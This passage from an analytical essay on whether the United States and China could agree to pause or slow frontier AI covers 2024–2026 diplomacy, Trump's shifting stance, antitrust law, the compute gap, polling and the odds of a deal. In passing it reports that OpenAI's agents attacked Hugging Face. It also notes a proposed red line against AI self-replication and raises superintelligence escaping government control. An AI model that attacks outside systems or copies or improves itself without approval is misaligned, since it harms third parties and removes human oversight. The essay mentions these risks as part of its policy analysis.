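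An agreement could also make a violation less useful. New START limited launchers in storage as well as those in service, so that neither the United States nor Russia could expand its forces quickly if it left the treaty. A limit on the total stock of chips would similarly prevent a country from quickly expanding its AI development if it left an agreement.

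## Whether the United States and China would agree

The United States and China would both have to want any agreement to slow AI. By early December 2026 they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but neither had committed to slowing frontier AI development.

### What the talks have produced

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

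Under Trump, AI returned to the agenda at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work out how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and thought China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), officials discussed AI again shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. During that visit, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) saw no major breakthroughs but reported that some experts valued working groups that could stop problems from escalating.

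Each government published its own account of the deal, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so when an American official mentions a superintelligence dialogue, they mean talks about AI in general. A treaty that limited superintelligence in that sense would apply to all AI, including every chatbot.

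Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also depends on companies to notice incidents and warn their governments, and in July OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

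Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it limits how armed forces use AI, not how capable AI becomes. It is also an easy promise to make, because neither government wants machines to start a war on their own.

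The two governments still disagree over China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened that access, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a friendly meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. A meeting that included Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

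Small agreements sometimes come before large ones. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a crisis hotline, and they signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating the ban for almost five years, while American and Chinese officials have not started to negotiate limits on frontier AI.

### Trump's changing position

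On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Ten days later, before talks with Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said that day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described as a sign of some openness to boundaries.

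On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On the day he and Xi discussed minimum guardrails, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

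In about ten weeks, Trump went from dismissing the danger to accepting some small precautions. He still insisted that the United States stay ahead, and a pause would threaten that lead. Supporters of a deal can take some comfort from how quickly he changes his mind, but Chinese negotiators may wonder how long any promise would last.

Trump's administration has done more to control advanced AI than his speeches suggest. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the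 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The episode shows that an American government can take a frontier model off the market without asking Congress. It is less useful as a precedent for a pause, because the models already existed. A pause would have to stop a company from training a model inside its own data centres, which would probably require a new law. The administration was also still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information, and a rival government cannot rely on tests it knows nothing about.

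### Congress and the law on competition

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by Transformer, found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. Trump could still veto such legislation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his consent. The law firm WilmerHale expects them to do both, which could reveal more about how AI companies divide their compute than the companies have published.

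A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so it would need Republican support. A president can instead make an agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a later president can easily abandon it, as Trump did. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so China would have to decide how much to give up for a promise that might last only two years.

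American companies could try to slow down together without waiting for Congress or China, but antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn a plain agreement to restrict output without considering its benefits, but they weigh the benefits and harms of joint technical standards case by case. A pact to delay better models looks a lot like a restriction on output, though the companies would call it a safety standard. Customers who could show that the pact harmed them could sue for three times their losses.

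The companies' best defence would be that competition makes them careless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court ruled that competitors cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. An AI company might argue that its case is different by pointing to a specific hazard and a specific test, which is one reason to tie a slowdown to safety milestones instead of dates.

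Antitrust law does not rule out every way for companies to slow down. A company can slow down on its own, and rivals may lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It could probably cover some cooperation on AI safety, but only if the president wanted it to. Antitrust law is hardly an obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, because American companies would be obeying a federal law and would not need a pact among themselves.

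### What China says it wants

China has asked for international rules on AI more consistently than the United States has. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. His proposal was mainly about sharing technology, especially with developing countries, and coordinating standards. It did not include inspectors or a limit on capability. Earlier that year Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had told the World Economic Forum that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He was arguing for investment in safety, but he assumed that AI development would speed up.

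China's domestic plans emphasise using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" programme, announced in August 2025, aims to have AI agents and devices in very wide use by 2030. A pause on frontier training alone would interfere less with that goal than with the plans of an American company whose investors expect superintelligence.

Some leading Chinese scientists go further than their government. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades. If he is right, a pause of a year or two would be much too short. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, joined other Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no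 AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Amodei now wants American law to set a similar limit on recursive self-improvement.

These scientists have some influence. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, and Zeng has advised both Chinese and international bodies. Their support is weak evidence that the Chinese leadership wants a deal, but a leader who did want one would find respected experts at home to defend it.

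Chinese laboratories kept up their pace after the American calls in September for a slowdown. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled the leading American models. Moonshot did, however, remove material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Next Web. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, though the previous version had scored only 33%. A company that accepts a weaker product to prevent misuse might accept common safety rules, but stopping its next training run would be a much larger concession.

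### What a freeze would mean for the country behind

China's largest AI data centres are much smaller than America's. On 6 November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. That estimate compares only two sites. In 2025 Epoch AI had found that the United States held about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

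The American lead is smaller in models than in chips. The best models with public weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Laboratories can learn from published research and rivals' models, but they cannot acquire a chip factory that way. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, though he also says it has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy because it wants to build up its own industry.

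These figures could mean that China would gain from a freeze. A freeze would keep the leading country from advancing further, and China could use the time to improve its factories and spread existing AI through its economy. China would also no longer have to fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A partly for this reason.

The other reading is that a freeze would keep China in second place. Chinese leaders might suspect that the United States wanted to stop only because it was ahead, and the new chip controls would strengthen that suspicion. They would have historical grounds for it. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States and Britain each. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China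 denounced the 1963 nuclear test ban as an attempt to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb the next year. It signed a comprehensive test ban in September 1996, two months after completing its final series of tests.

Whether a freeze would help China catch up or preserve the American lead depends largely on how it is worded. If nobody may train a model more capable than the world's best, Chinese laboratories can continue until they catch up, while the leading American ones cannot advance. If each country promises not to surpass its own best model, China remains behind for as long as the pause lasts. Similarly, equal limits on chips would help China catch up, while freezing each country's existing stock would preserve the American advantage.

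If the limit is low enough, the gap in computing power is almost irrelevant. Epoch AI put the largest data centre in May at about 760,000 H100s, and 7% of that is about 53,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 53,000 H100s would need about nine months to train another Grok 4, which is close to the longest training run that makes economic sense. But they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, in about 13 hours, and the American site could do so in under an hour. Neither country would gain much from that difference, so China ought to find the draft treaty more appealing than a pause at today's frontier. For the same reason, the United States would give up more under the treaty.

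American officials currently see their lead as protection. Bessent says it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. If he is right, each month of a pause would weaken that defence. But the lead also gives the United States something to trade. It could relax its chip controls in return for inspections, though it would have to offer more for them later if Chinese factories catch up. It would also have to be careful about which chips it sold, because they would help China advance faster if it broke the agreement.

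### Countries left outside

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute. Other countries had about 10% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked in 2025. With that share, they could not overtake the United States while it was racing, but one of them might if the United States stopped for long enough.

Several other countries could also prevent an agreement from working, because they control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. These countries have a strong reason to ask for a say in the terms, because they would lose sales if the treaty limited production, while the United States and China would keep the chips they already have.

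Poorer countries have little compute to give up, but they have other objections. A pause might delay medical advances they badly need, and they would have no vote on an executive council of only the United States and China. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty answered a similar objection by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology for countries that had no nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could promise access to existing models and to computing power in monitored data centres, which would fit with what China has been offering developing countries.

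The United Nations is an obvious place to negotiate such terms, and the General Assembly voted in 2025 to create both a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. But that September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose centralised control of AI. The European Union can act on its own. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. This gives it some leverage over American companies, though a company could keep a model out of Europe and use it for research at home.

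### What the public would support

Polls in the United States have for years found majority support for slower AI development, but the size of the majority depends on how the question is asked. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, the polling company YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause on some large-scale AI development, depending on how the pause was described. That same month, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support in a poll that used more neutral wording and offered a middle answer.

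Later polls offered other choices. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters in July 2023 whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up. In spring 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as fast as possible. That autumn the Future of Life Institute asked when, if ever, developers should be allowed to build superhuman AI.

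| Poll | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 American adults | Supporting, opposing or being neutral about a pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Slowing AI development or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or the fastest development even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
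| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Several policies on superhuman AI, from fast development to never building it | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% fast, unregulated development |

The highest figure, 80%, comes from the question proposing the mildest measure. Someone can support safety rules that slow AI a little and still oppose a pause. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe with people who never want it, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. Two of the organisations also campaign for restrictions, which is a reason to read their questions carefully.

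These polls asked about slowing AI in general, not about a treaty under which China would catch up. Most people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician who opposed a deal could appeal to that view, and a poll that mentioned it might get quite different results. The polls also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support for restraint.

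The Chinese public seems more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample came from people with internet access and was probably more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Public opinion puts less pressure on a government that does not face competitive elections. But the difference in opinion would matter for a prohibition that could be lifted only with strong public support, because Chinese people might be ready to lift it long before Americans were.

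### How likely a deal is

Amodei puts the chances of a verifiable global pause that included China at "very low", but he thinks a slowdown could happen without one, International Business Times reports. He argues that democracies could regulate their own companies because chip controls, better laboratory security and action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would hold China back. He also thinks China would slow itself somewhat, because AI is "a mundane political threat to the CCP", its ruling Communist Party, and that the two sides would negotiate a few limits, such as incident hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses.

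The claim about the Communist Party has a precedent, since the party began a severe crackdown on its own technology companies in 2020. But a government that fears what chatbots might tell its citizens can censor public products and still let a secret military project continue. Amodei's approach also has a built-in conflict, because measures meant to hold China back may convince its leaders that talk of safety is a cover for American dominance, making negotiated limits less likely. The measures could instead make limits more likely if China wanted relief from them badly enough to accept inspections.

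Altman sounds more hopeful. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argues that the two countries should cooperate on safety rules while they compete for leadership. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a shared risk alongside continuing competition. The most likely next steps are agreements on incidents, testing and military use, which would let the two countries cooperate without either giving up its position in the race. Exchanging testing methods might eventually help the two governments agree on how to measure a capability cap. A pause is much less likely while the American president makes staying ahead a condition of any guardrail.

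That could change if either leader came to believe that superintelligence would escape his own government's control. An accident much worse than the one in July might persuade them. There may be little time if Kokotajlo is right that AI research will more likely than not be fully automated in 2027. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. At that speed, negotiations that began at the Miami summit would end in the middle of 2029. Governments can move faster when both want a result. The final round of talks on the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks, once the negotiators had agreed to leave out underground tests.
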